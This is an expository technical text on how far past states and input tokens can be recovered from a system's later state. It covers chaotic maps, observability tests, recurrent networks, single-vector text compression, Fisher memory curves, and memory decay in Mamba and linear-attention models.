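Chaotic attractors have expanding directions, which make prediction harder but can help with retrodiction, the inference of past states. If a difference doubles at every step, a reading with an error of 0.001 after ten steps fixes the starting value to within about a millionth. Process noise also has little effect on the estimate. Disturbances of 0.001 per step leave an error of about 0.0006 in the starting value, however long the run. The corresponding error for the fast contracting direction is 1,211 after 20 steps. The past state along any contracting directions of the chaotic attractor remains as hard to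 recover as before.

Trajectories in a bounded region can't keep stretching apart for long unless they also fold back, and in some systems this folding sends different states to the same state. Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)). A start of 0.35 leads to 0.91, 0.3276 and then 0.8811. Each value has two possible predecessors, so someone who knows only the last value has eight candidate starts. She can locate each one precisely, since near 0.35, for instance, an error of 0.001 in the final value causes an error of less than 0.0002 in the start. But she can't tell from the final value which candidate is right, and the number of candidates doubles with every further step.

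Two of the candidates, 0.35 and 0.65, lead to exactly the same next value, so no later reading can separate them. Folding is therefore another way to lose uniqueness, and singular values don't detect it because the map's derivative is nonzero at both points. Dingle and colleagues try to narrow the list by ranking candidates by simplicity, assuming the true start has a short description. This helps for some of the maps they tested but not others.

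### A rank test for nonlinear systems

In 1977, Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener published a nonlinear version of the observability rank test. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) explains the test for continuous time with constant inputs. The nonlinear test replaces the stack of C, CA, CA² and so on with the derivatives, with respect to the state, of the output and its successive rates of change. For a system that moves in steps, the equivalent test stacks the derivatives of G(h), G(F(h)), G(F(F(h))) and so on. If the rank equals the number of entries in the state, no other state close to h produces the same outputs.

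If the engineer reads only u in the curve example, two successive readings give the rows [1, 0] and [0.99 − 0.2u, 0.1]. These rows are linearly independent at every state, so the system passes the test.

Unlike the linear test, this test can only show that a state is distinguishable from nearby states, and failing it is inconclusive. If h never changes and the output is h², the state h = 3 passes because the derivative there is 6, but h = −3 always produces the same output. If the output is h³ instead, h = 0 fails because the derivative there is zero, even though no other state gives an output of zero.

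Like the linear test, this one doesn't measure accuracy. Readings of u at steps 20 and 21 pass it, but errors of 0.001 in those readings produce an error of nearly 15,000 in w(0). Villaverde cites models of cancer chemotherapy whose parameters were identifiable in theory but not from the available data.

### Reconstructing chaotic waves

Frank and colleagues tested these limits by simulating chaotic waves on a ring with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The trajectories quickly approach a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the simulation's state space.

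| Ring length | Numbers in the state | Manifold dimension, d | 2d + 1 | Largest Lyapunov exponent (per time unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 64 | 8 | 17 | 0.05 |
| 44 | 64 | 18 | 37 | 0.083 |
| 66 | 72 | 28 | 57 | 0.087 |

Judging by its singular values at 1,000 starting points on the shortest ring, the Jacobian soon became numerically singular. Its numerical rank fell further as the period grew, up to the maximum of 20 time units.

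They then tried to recover starts from noise-free readings of the wave at a few places and times, always including the final time and never the start. According to their theory, d readings are generally enough if the first guess is already close, and with 2d + 1 readings, no two starts on the manifold should generally match the same data. For each ring, they tested 20 true starts and ran searches from 400 guesses for each. Among the searches that closely matched the readings, only a few percent recovered the trajectory accurately when there were fewer than d readings, while almost all did when there were more than 2d + 1. One search with just four readings matched them with a mean squared error of 4.3 × 10⁻³⁰, but its trajectory had a similarity of only 0.04 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. With too few readings, a close match was very weak evidence that the search had found the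 right start.

Fibres also often caused searches to drift to starts off the manifold whose trajectories soon became nearly indistinguishable from the true one. When Frank and colleagues judged accuracy on only the last three quarters of each trajectory, most of these apparent failures disappeared. To pull guesses back towards the manifold, they ran each one forward briefly and used the result as a new guess for the start. This worked in their tests because all the true starts lay on or very near the manifold. If the true start were well off the manifold, the same procedure would favour the wrong member of the fibre, and the mistake would not show up in late readings.

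The expanding directions were less helpful here than the doubling example suggests. They define the starting state more sharply, but they also magnify numerical errors and make the latest readings dominate the search. Frank and colleagues therefore limited each reconstruction to a time span of about one over the largest exponent, or 20 time units on the shortest ring. Some searches still failed. With 16 readings on that ring, one search stalled far from the answer, while another succeeded from a worse first guess.

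### Poor conditioning without loss of uniqueness

In *Attractors and initial-condition sensitivity in Horndeski cosmologies*, Ageeva and Sharofeev (2026) study a case in which an initial state becomes hard to recover but remains unique. In their models of the early universe, a scalar field changes over time and affects how space expands or contracts. They ask how an error in the field's later velocity affects an estimate of its earlier velocity. Because there is only one number to recover, the Jacobian is a single derivative, J, of the later velocity with respect to the earlier one. The error in the estimated earlier velocity is 1/|J| times the error in the later velocity.

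One calculation follows the field in a model of an expanding universe until the variable used to track it has fallen from 100 to 50. The error grows by a factor of 57 to 77, depending on the solution. A simpler calculation that ignores gravity's effect on the field gives about 66 in each case. But J is the exponential of a finite number, so it can't be zero anywhere on a regular stretch of the evolution. Nearby starting points therefore remain distinct, as in the fast direction of the linear model.

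The model of a contracting universe has one solution that attracts nearby solutions and another that repels them. Each time the tracking variable halves, errors in the inferred starting velocity grow about 3.5-fold near the attracting solution and shrink by about the same factor near the repelling one. The observer also has to know which of two possible rates of expansion or contraction the universe followed. Each rate gives a separate history, and the final velocity alone doesn't determine which one occurred, however precisely it is measured.

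The error growth factors also depend on what the observer measures. In one expanding solution, errors in the field's velocity grow about 4,700-fold when she works backwards. If she instead infers the initial expansion rate from the final one, the error hardly changes. The evolution is the same in both cases, but by the end a tiny difference in velocity corresponds to a much larger difference in the expansion rate. The singular values of a neural network's Jacobian likewise depend on how the activations are scaled, so an investigator can use them to judge how well she can recover the initial state only after she has specified the errors in her final measurements.

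## Why a finite set of possible inputs changes the answer

In the linear model, the starting values could be any real numbers, so the engineer had to locate a point on a continuous line. A language model instead reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so she only has to work out which of those tokens it read. Her estimate can be wrong by almost half the distance to the nearest alternative and still identify the right token.

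In the fast direction, a reading after 20 steps with an error of one ten-millionth gives a starting value that is off by about 0.1. But if she knows that h2 started at either 0 or 1, she will pick the wrong one only about once in a million tries. She still needs a precise reading, because with the original error of 0.001 she would do hardly better than guessing.

Inputs are also easier to recover than the initial state because new ones keep arriving. After 20 steps, the initial state has shrunk 20 times, but the latest input has only just entered.

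### A contracting state that stores its inputs

Suppose the hidden state is a single number, and at each step the network adds a bit b(t), which is 0 or 1, and halves the result:

h(t+1) = (h(t) + b(t)) / 2

After T steps, the state is

h(T) = b(T−1)/2 + b(T−2)/4 + … + b(0)/2ᵀ + h(0)/2ᵀ

This update is a contraction, so the initial state soon has a negligible effect. But the inputs are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are the place values of a binary fraction. If h(0) is at least 0 and less than 1, the first T binary digits of h(T) are therefore the inputs, starting with the latest.

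For example, if the state starts at 0 and receives 1, 0, 1 and 1, it moves through 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125. In binary, 0.8125 is 0.1101, and the digits after the point are the inputs in reverse order. The engineer can also work backwards one step at a time. Since 0.8125 is at least one half, the last bit was 1, and the previous state was 2 × 0.8125 − 1 = 0.625. She repeats this until she has all four bits.

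In exact arithmetic, this single number can store a text of any length. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out that the famous proof that recurrent networks can carry out any computation also relies on infinite precision. With eight binary places, the state contains only the last eight inputs. Each new bit takes the first place, moves the others down by one and pushes the oldest out. The result is the same whether the network drops the extra digits at every step or the engineer drops them when she reads the final state.

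### Separation and precision

An error that can go either way is more troublesome than dropping digits, which always lowers the reading. Suppose one run receives nineteen 0s and then a 1, while another receives nineteen 1s and then a 0. Starting from 0, they end at 0.5 and about 0.499999. Their final states differ by less than a millionth, even though their inputs differ at every step.

To see what determines the gap, we can let the contraction factor a vary:

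h(t+1) = a h(t) + (1 − a) b(t)

If the state starts between 0 and 1, it stays there. A final bit of 0 puts it between 0 and a, and a final bit of 1 puts it between 1 − a and 1. These intervals are separate if a is less than 1/2, touch if a is 1/2, as in the earlier example, and overlap if a is greater. When they are separate, two histories whose most recent difference is in the kth bit from the end lead to states at least (1 − 2a)aᵏ⁻¹ apart. The engineer can be certain of the last k bits if this distance is more than twice her largest possible error.

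The table assumes that her reading is off by at most 0.001 and that the run is long.

| Factor a | Gap between the two intervals | Recent bits she can always read | Share of h(0) left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 4 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.618 | Overlap | 0 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Strong contraction quickly makes old bits too small to read, while weak contraction leaves the states from different histories too close together to tell apart. The entry for 0.5 is a worst case. If the bits are random, the latest one is in doubt only when the state is within 0.001 of one half, which happens in about one run in 500.

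With a factor of 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, even a perfect reading of the final state can't determine the inputs, because different histories can lead to exactly the same state. This factor satisfies 1 = a + a², so a 1 in the latest position contributes exactly as much as 1s in the two positions before it. From the same starting state, the histories 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 therefore lead to the same state, and the states remain identical if the same inputs follow. After 20 steps, the 1,048,576 possible histories lead to only 28,656 different final states. More of the initial state survives than with a factor of 0.5.

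Such exact collisions happen only with special factors. At 0.6, for example, two different histories of the same length that begin from the same state never end in the same state. In practice, this would help the engineer little, because the intervals still overlap and some very different histories end extremely close together.

### Fractal encoding in recurrent networks

With a = 1/3, the latest bit puts the state in the lower or upper third of the range, and the middle third stays empty. The bit before it puts the state in the lower or upper third of that interval, and so on for earlier bits. The reachable states form a fractal, a set that repeats its structure at ever smaller scales.

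*Building Predictive Models from Fractal Representations of Symbolic Sequences* (Tiňo and Dorffner) uses this kind of encoding to predict sequences. It maps blocks of symbols to points in a cube, with blocks that share longer endings placed closer together. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* (Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén) shows that recurrent networks with small weights organise their states in a similar way even before training. If each input multiplies the distance between such a network's states by at most a, where a < 1, two histories that share their last L inputs lead to states no further apart than aᴸ times the width of the state space. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiňo, 2003) proves that a machine with access to only a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate these networks as closely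 as desired. In the halving example, the last eight inputs determine the state to within 1/256.

That result limits how far back an observer can usefully look, but doesn't guarantee that she can read the recent inputs. She can read them only if different inputs send the network to separate regions. Tiňo and Hammer show in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that the regions are separate if the smallest distance between the effects of two inputs exceeds the width of the state space multiplied by the largest singular value of the recurrent weights. In the one-number model, this sufficient condition is 1 − a > a, or a < 1/2.

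Tiňo and Hammer also bound the fractal's dimension, which describes how quickly the number of distinguishable states grows as precision improves. For a = 1/3 and two equally likely symbols, the dimension is 0.63. Each step stores one bit of input and uses log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of precision, so each bit of precision reveals 0.63 bits of history. If rules restrict which sequences can occur, there are fewer histories to distinguish, and the bound on the dimension falls. They tested the bounds by feeding 10,000 random symbols to small untrained networks, and the measured dimensions fell between the bounds. Training can move a network away from this contracting behaviour.

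### How many tokens a state can distinguish

Whatever the update, a simple count limits how much text a state can store. A state of n numbers with b usable bits each has at most 2ⁿᵇ distinguishable values. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ different texts of length L. If every text is to have its own state, Vᴸ can't exceed 2ⁿᵇ, so

L ≤ nb / log₂ V

A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 requires about 17 bits, so the limit is about 3,860 tokens. If noise leaves only ten usable bits in each number, the limit falls to about 2,410. Above the limit, some texts must share a state, and each extra token reduces the largest fraction of equally likely texts that could be recovered correctly by a factor of 128,000.

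GPT-2-small's last vector, stored at 16 bits per number, can encode at most 786 arbitrary tokens, but the model accepts up to 1,024. Some full-length prompts must therefore produce identical stored vectors. This is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts almost always lead to different last vectors, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

A network can reach the limit if it uses every bit efficiently. Seventeen binary digits are enough to give each of 128,000 tokens its own code, so 17 numbers can each store one digit of every code. If each number follows the halving rule and has 16 binary places, together they store exactly the last 16 tokens, the most the bound allows. But a network need not use its state this way. Its update may merge histories, as the factor 0.618 does, or confine the state to a small part of the available space, so a real state may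 contain far less recoverable text than the bound allows.

The ceiling applies to arbitrary text, in which any token can follow any other. Ordinary prose is much more predictable. A token to which a language model assigns probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of new information, called its surprisal. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3.6 to 4.1 bits per token for a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on passages from books. At 4 bits per token, 65,536 bits could in principle distinguish typical passages of about 16,400 tokens. The observer would need the same language model to decode them, and text the model can't predict, such as a random password, would still need nearly its full number of bits.

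### Packing 1,568 tokens into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model could reproduce from a single vector. They placed an extra vector before the text, where the model would normally receive a token's vector, and left the model's weights unchanged. For each text, an optimiser started with a random vector and adjusted it for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict that text more accurately.

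This design starts with a known text and searches for a vector that reproduces it. The engineer instead has a vector from an ordinary run and doesn't know what text, if any, it contains. The experiment therefore shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a model creates them when it processes text.

Kuratov and colleagues used books, fan fiction published after the models' release, and random sequences of words. They counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the correct text before each one. The largest model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, has input vectors of 4,096 numbers.

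| Text | Longest successful length (tokens) | Extra tokens predicted because of the vector | Information supplied by the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model could reproduce twice as much prose as random text, but the vector supplied nearly the same number of bits in each case. The model could predict more of the prose from its own knowledge of language. Kuratov and colleagues found that the vector could encode a full text if the text's total surprisal was below a threshold specific to the model. For longer or less predictable texts, the vector removed only a roughly constant number of bits of uncertainty.

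About 4,900 bits is only 7% of the 65,536 that the vector could hold at 16 bits per number. Some of the capacity is unused because more than one vector can produce the same text. Searches from different random starts found very different vectors for the same text, and a straight line between two of them always passed through vectors that produced errors. The packed vector also takes up more disk space than the raw text.

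### Exact generation and fragile vectors

A model can meet the 99% criterion and still fail in practice, because when it generates text on its own, it has to continue from its own mistakes. In one set of tests by Tarasov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding text, but only 0.4% when it generated freely. Nearly all the original errors were in the first two tokens, and they threw off everything that followed.

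Tarasov and colleagues then required perfect reproduction. They started with one token and added one at a time until the optimiser could no longer find a vector that reproduced the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens exactly in their main test and 1,064 in another set of runs, so the original finding largely holds under the stricter criterion. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also reports exact generation from a single optimised vector. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two optimised vectors to generate hundreds of accurate tokens in a single pass through the model.

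*CoRoVA* (2025), a project on code completion, found that even small changes to a packed vector often produced completely different text. In the same project, a small network trained to convert text directly into packed vectors, without a separate search each time, could only memorise a small set of examples.

Packed vectors also interfere with the model's normal work. Tarasov and colleagues placed them before questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the right continuation of a passage. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though it could still read the original passage. This suggests that the optimiser finds vectors that make the model recite a text, and that these vectors needn't resemble the states the model forms when it reads the same text normally.

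How much text can be recovered from a vector also depends on the network that decodes it. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained it, it could reproduce an average of 97 tokens from one vector. The average was 400 with four layers and 1,438 with all 32. The engineer's saved vector comes after the last layer, and in an ordinary run only the output map acts on it. Even if the vector contains enough information to identify a long text, she would need some other way to decode it.

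## Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network overwrites its fixed-size state at every step, so the limits from the linear model apply to it directly. But its gates, training and nonlinear functions determine how fast each direction of the state shrinks.

### The Jacobian product behind vanishing gradients

Researchers first met these limits as a training problem. To train a recurrent network, an algorithm has to work out how a change in an early state would have altered the error at the end. It multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps in between:

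P = J(T−1) J(T−2) ⋯ J(t)

The gradient at step t is Pᵀ times the gradient at step T. If P is tiny, the gradient vanishes, and the algorithm gets almost no signal about what the network should have stored early on. *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2019) traces the study of vanishing gradients to Hochreiter in 1991 and Bengio and colleagues in 1994.

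The matrix P that carries gradients back from h(T) to h(t) also determines how accurately h(t) can be inferred from h(T). A small difference d in h(t) becomes Pd in h(T), so a reading of h(T) with noise of variance r² gives Fisher information PᵀP/r² about h(t). Suppose a single unit follows h(t+1) = tanh(h(t) + x(t)), and its inputs hold it near 0.9. The derivative of each step is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so P is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ after ten steps. Dividing an error of 0.001 in the final reading by P gives an error of about 16,000 in the inferred start, though the state can only lie between −1 and 1. An exact reading would still identify the start, because tanh never maps two values to the same result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a network that uses it can reach the same final state from different starts.

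Good gradients don't guarantee good recovery, because recovering the whole state requires every direction, while training requires only those that affect the error. A network may train well because ten directions keep singular values near 1, even if the singular values of hundreds of others shrink toward zero.

### Networks that forget their start by design

In an *echo state network*, a large, randomly connected recurrent part keeps fixed weights, and training adjusts only the connections from it to the outputs. This requires the *echo state property*, meaning that the effect of the initial state vanishes over time. Otherwise, the same inputs could produce different outputs depending on the network's initial state. *Re-visiting the echo state property* (2012) shows that a spectral radius below 1 doesn't guarantee the property, although this is a widely used test for it. The spectral radius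 is the size of the weight matrix's largest eigenvalue.

A network with two units shows how the test can go wrong:

h1(t+1) = tanh(2h1(t) − 2h2(t) + 2)

h2(t+1) = tanh(2h1(t) − 2h2(t) + 10)

The square of this weight matrix is zero, so its spectral radius is zero. Without the tanh, the initial state would have no effect after two steps. But the constant input of 10 holds h2 almost exactly at 1, which leaves h1(t+1) ≈ tanh(2h1(t)), the system with two basins described earlier. If h2 starts at 1, the network therefore retains the sign of h1's initial value forever.

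A safer condition is that the largest singular value of the weights is below 1. Since tanh never increases differences, each step then shrinks the gap between two hidden states that receive the same input. Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how quickly this happens in networks of 32 units by giving the same inputs to two copies of a network that started in different states. With a largest singular value of 0.9, the gap fell below 2% of its first measured value in six further steps, although the condition guarantees this only within 38. The gap was multiplied by about 0.465 at each step.

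Chang attributes the extra speed to the flattening of tanh at large values, but the random weights may matter just as much. In a large matrix of independent random entries, the largest eigenvalue is about half the largest singular value, which would give a factor of 0.45 even without the tanh. An engineer who relied on the guaranteed rate would greatly overestimate how much of the initial state remained.

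### How much a noisy state retains about past inputs

Once the start is gone, the state depends only on the inputs and any noise. In 2008, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky calculated how much a linear network retains about each input. Their network follows

h(t) = W h(t−1) + v s(t) + z(t)

where s(t) is a single number, v is the direction in which it enters the state, and z(t) is fresh noise of variance 1 in every unit. In the form that Orhan and Pitkow give, the Fisher information in the present state about the input k steps ago is

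J(k) = vᵀ(Wᵀ)ᵏ C⁻¹ Wᵏ v, where C = I + WWᵀ + W²(W²)ᵀ + …

Wᵏv is what remains of the input after k steps, and C is the covariance of the accumulated noise. J(k) as a function of k is called the *Fisher memory curve*. The formula treats all the other inputs as known, so it overstates how well an observer who doesn't know them could recover this one.

For a single unit that keeps a fraction a of its state at each step, J(k) is (1 − a²)a²ᵏ:

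| Factor a | Latest input, J(0) | 10 steps ago | 100 steps ago | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.023 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0027 | 1 |

A network that forgets more slowly keeps old noise as well as old inputs, so it spreads the same total memory over a longer period. Ganguli and colleagues proved that this total is exactly 1, regardless of the number of units, for every stable network whose weight matrix is *normal* (its eigenvectors are perpendicular). For any network of N units, the total is at most N.

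For the total of J(k) to get near N, a network has to amplify each input before much noise is added. In a chain of 100 units, for example, each input could enter at the first unit, move along one unit per step, and double each time. Noise added along the way is doubled fewer times than the input, so J(k) levels off at about 0.75 and the total is about 75. If the chain passes signals along without amplifying them, J(k) is 1/(k+1) and the total is only about 5. But 99 doublings multiply a signal by 6 × 10²⁹, so no real network could do this for long. After 100 steps the input leaves the chain, and the state retains nothing about it, as in the two-slot system.

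A milder version helped in practice. Orhan and Pitkow trained nonlinear networks, starting from various initial weights, to read a sequence of 500 numbers and then reproduce the first ten. None of the runs that began with normal weights met the success criterion, but 46 of the 462 that began with a chain did.

*Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) extends the theory to a fixed number of steps n, which also covers networks whose states never shrink. Lee collects the totals for all input directions in one matrix, Mₙ, so that the total for direction v is vᵀMₙv. The trace of Mₙ is always N, because it equals the trace of C⁻¹C, with C now summed over n steps. The average total over all directions is therefore 1, and a network can increase the total in one direction only by reducing it in others. In one family of 32-unit networks, the best direction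 typically had a total of 7.7 and the worst 0.0008.

### When the information survives but the decoder fails

Lee also considers what happens if, after the network has finished writing to a memory, the stored values go through known, invertible updates with no new inputs or noise. The Fisher information doesn't change, even if the updates contract, because any noise already in the memory shrinks along with the signal. In one test, stored states went through 700 steps that each shrank them by 10%, or by a factor of about 10³² in total, and estimates of the stored input still matched the originals to within 10⁻¹⁴. Floating-point arithmetic made this possible, as it does for repeated halving.

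In the engineer's linear model, by contrast, the measurement added fixed-size noise after the shrinking. Continued noise inside the loop has a similar effect. When Lee left the memory connected to the noisy network that had written to it, information about the stored input fell more than 100-fold between steps 64 and 4,096.

Another of Lee's experiments shows that a trained decoder's failure doesn't prove that information is gone. The decoder had to identify which of two inputs the network had stored. In one type of network, it was right 77% of the time at step 128, where it had been trained. At four other steps, it was right about 50% of the time, which is chance, but a new decoder fitted at each of those steps still reached 77%. The updates had changed the coordinates in which the memory held the information, and applying the matching change of coordinates to a decoder restored its accuracy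 completely.

These systems were all linear with normally distributed noise, and Lee trained only their input directions and readouts, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in language models. It does show that a decoder's failure is weak evidence of lost information unless the decoder was refitted for the step in question.

### What a series of outputs can reveal

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, ask when an observer could determine the initial state from a series of outputs if she could also choose the inputs. Their networks have the form

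h(t+1) = σ(A h(t) + B x(t)), y(t) = C h(t)

where σ acts on each unit separately. Their theorem has two conditions:

- *The activation function.* Shifted and rescaled copies of σ must be linearly independent. This is true of the logistic function, and therefore of tanh, which is a rescaled version of it.
- *The input weights.* Every unit must receive some input, and no two units may have identical or exactly opposite input weights.

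Under these conditions, the network is observable if and only if it avoids two problems. The first is a difference between states that does not appear in the output and that A then reduces to zero. The second is a group of units that affects neither the output nor any unit outside the group. The network avoids both problems if A is invertible and every unit contributes to some output.

This is less demanding than the linear test. Take two units with input weights of 1 and 2:

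h1(t+1) = tanh(h1(t) + x(t))

h2(t+1) = tanh(h2(t) + 2x(t))

The observer sees only the sum h1 + h2, so the starting states (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 0.8. If she then supplies an input of 1, the next outputs are 1.823 and 1.897, and she can tell the starting states apart. Without the tanh, the input would add 3 to both sums, and the outputs would still be equal.

The theorem shows only that some sequence of inputs separates any two starts. If the input in this example stays at zero, the two runs give identical outputs forever. An engineer investigating a finished run has only the inputs that run received, and the theorem also assumes there is no noise. The condition on σ matters too, as Albertini and Sontag show with a counterexample in which σ is a sine, which is periodic, and the output is h1 − h2. The starts (0, 0) and (2π, 2π) then always give identical outputs.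 Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, extend the conditions to networks in which some units are linear.

### Gates, line attractors and reversible updates

Designers have tried several ways to make a recurrent state last longer. One is to let the network learn what to keep. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each number in the memory follows

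c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) c̃(t)

where f(t) is a *forget gate* between 0 and 1, c̃(t) is new content and i(t) sets how much of it to add. The direct contribution of an old value is the product of all the forget gates since. Gates of 0.99 preserve 13% of it over the engineer's 200 steps, while gates of 0.9 preserve less than a billionth. The network computes its gates from its inputs and state, so how far back she can see depends on the text. Chang notes that the contraction guarantee breaks down when a forget gate reaches 1, which often happens in tasks that require a long memory. The numbers with such gates are the best places to look for old information.

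Another is a *line attractor*, the line of fixed points described earlier, although noise can move the stored position. *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks*, which models memory in the brain, describes how noise turns a line attractor into a "slow stochastic manifold" on which memories gradually fade.

An *orthogonal* update rotates the state without shrinking it, which prevents vanishing gradients in a linear network. Noise added to the state at each step still accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, so the error in recovering an input from 200 steps ago is about 14 times the noise added at one step. Orhan and Pitkow add that a nonlinear activation function stops an orthogonal network from preserving distances.

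Someone can recompute a reversible network's earlier states exactly, but only if they also have the inputs. For example, undoing h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t) requires x(t). A network that cannot discard information also runs into the counting bound on a fixed-size state. MacKay and colleagues avoided this limit by storing the forgotten bits outside the state.

### Predicting a state from the one after it

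Chang trains a recurrent network together with a second, smaller network, the *backward projector*, which receives h(t+1) and predicts h(t). The projector doesn't receive the input x(t) and learns to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average of all the states that could have come before h(t+1), weighted by their probability, rather than an exact reversal of the network's step.

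That average can be very different from an inverse. Suppose h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t), where the inputs are random and normally distributed, and h has a long-run standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows x(t) can recover h(t) exactly by subtracting x(t) from h(t+1) and doubling the result. The best projector, which doesn't have x(t), halves h(t+1) instead. Its typical error is 0.87, compared with 1 for a guess made without seeing h(t+1). When a state has several possible predecessors, the average may not even be one of them. In the logistic map, 0.91 can come from 0.35 or 0.65. The best projector would output 0.5, which the map sends to 1 rather than 0.91.

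A low prediction error can also mean that the state changes slowly. For a network that computes the running average of its inputs, Chang proves that the best prediction of h(t) is h(t+1). A network whose state never changed would have zero prediction error. Chang adds the prediction error to the training objective, so the network learns predictable states. In two simulated tasks, this reduced the accumulated prediction error by 43% and 58%, while the error on the task rose by about 7%. Chang wants a state that settles early enough to rely on, and the method is better suited to that than to reconstructing a run.

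Chang also claims that if the inputs are independent, the best estimate of h(t) from the state k steps later approaches the overall average of h(t) at least as fast as ρᵏ, where ρ is the contraction factor. This is right for the example above, in which the best estimate is 0.5ᵏh(t+k). But the halving network from the previous section is a counterexample. It contracts by half at each step, yet when it receives random bits, the binary digits of its final state contain every earlier state exactly. The bound must need some further condition, such as noise that blurs those digits.

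### Why contracting networks are easier to run in parallel

A recurrent network normally has to compute its states one after another, which makes poor use of modern chips. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a way to compute them in parallel. The algorithm starts with a guess for every state, measures how far each guess is from what the network's update would produce from the previous one, and corrects all the guesses together. It repeats the measurement and correction until the guesses match the update.

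If the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative, errors shrink over the run, so a guessed trajectory that nearly satisfies the network's update rule at every step is close to the true one. For a run of T steps, the method's running time then grows at most in proportion to (log T)² instead of T. In a chaotic network, a guess can satisfy the rule almost perfectly and still be far from the true trajectory, and the corrections converge too slowly to be useful.

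The property that makes these networks fast also makes their initial states hard to recover. This trade-off applies only to networks that are nonlinear in their state, because with a linear update the algorithm finishes in one round regardless of the exponent.

### How long Mamba and linear-attention models retain tokens

Most current language models with a fixed-size state use updates that are linear in that state. *Mamba* is a family of state-space models in which each number in the state follows

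h(t) = e^(ΔA) h(t−1) + ΔB x(t)

A is negative, and the model computes the gate Δ from the current token's internal vector. With A at −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value, while a Δ of 5 keeps less than 1%. The factor multiplying the old value is never exactly zero, so it shrinks the state without reducing rank.

*Linear attention* stores a matrix, and each token adds the product of its key and value to that matrix. Some versions first multiply the old matrix by a forget gate. Others use the *delta rule*, which partly or wholly replaces what the matrix already held under the new key. When the replacement is full, the linear map applied to the old matrix loses rank, so the replaced content cannot be recovered from the new matrix alone.

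Parts of a single model's memory can retain information for very different lengths of time. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports how long each of the 15 parts of a model's matrix memory took to decay to 1/e, or 37%, of its original strength. Six took one to three tokens and nine took between 5 and 322, although the design had not assigned short or long decay times to particular parts. At a steady rate, the slowest part would keep 54% of its content over 200 tokens, while a part with a decay time of 5 tokens would keep a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

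The trained weights fix much of this variation before the model reads any text. *DASC* (2026) estimated retention times from the weights of three models that combine linear and ordinary attention, and compared them with the decay observed on real prompts. The median correlations were 0.80 for Qwen3-Next, 0.86 for Kimi-Linear and 0.90 for Kimi-K3. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) finds that some Mamba layers have factors closer to one and tend to retain information for longer.

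Decay rates don't show which words survive in a model's state. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained decoders to rebuild a text from the final states of an unmodified Mamba model, and scored its overlap with the original out of 100. The 130-million-parameter model scored 98.6 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 on 128 tokens and 66.6 on 256. It scored 0.5 on 256 random numbers.

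In news text, the reconstructions omitted 51% of numbers and 36% of the words in organisations' names. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 23% and 12%. Hossain and colleagues found that numbers were also the category whose individual tokens appeared least often in the training data. They acknowledge that the decoder may have caused some of the omissions, so an omitted word may still have been in the state. A correctly reconstructed word must have been in the state, unless the decoder could have guessed it from the rest of the text.

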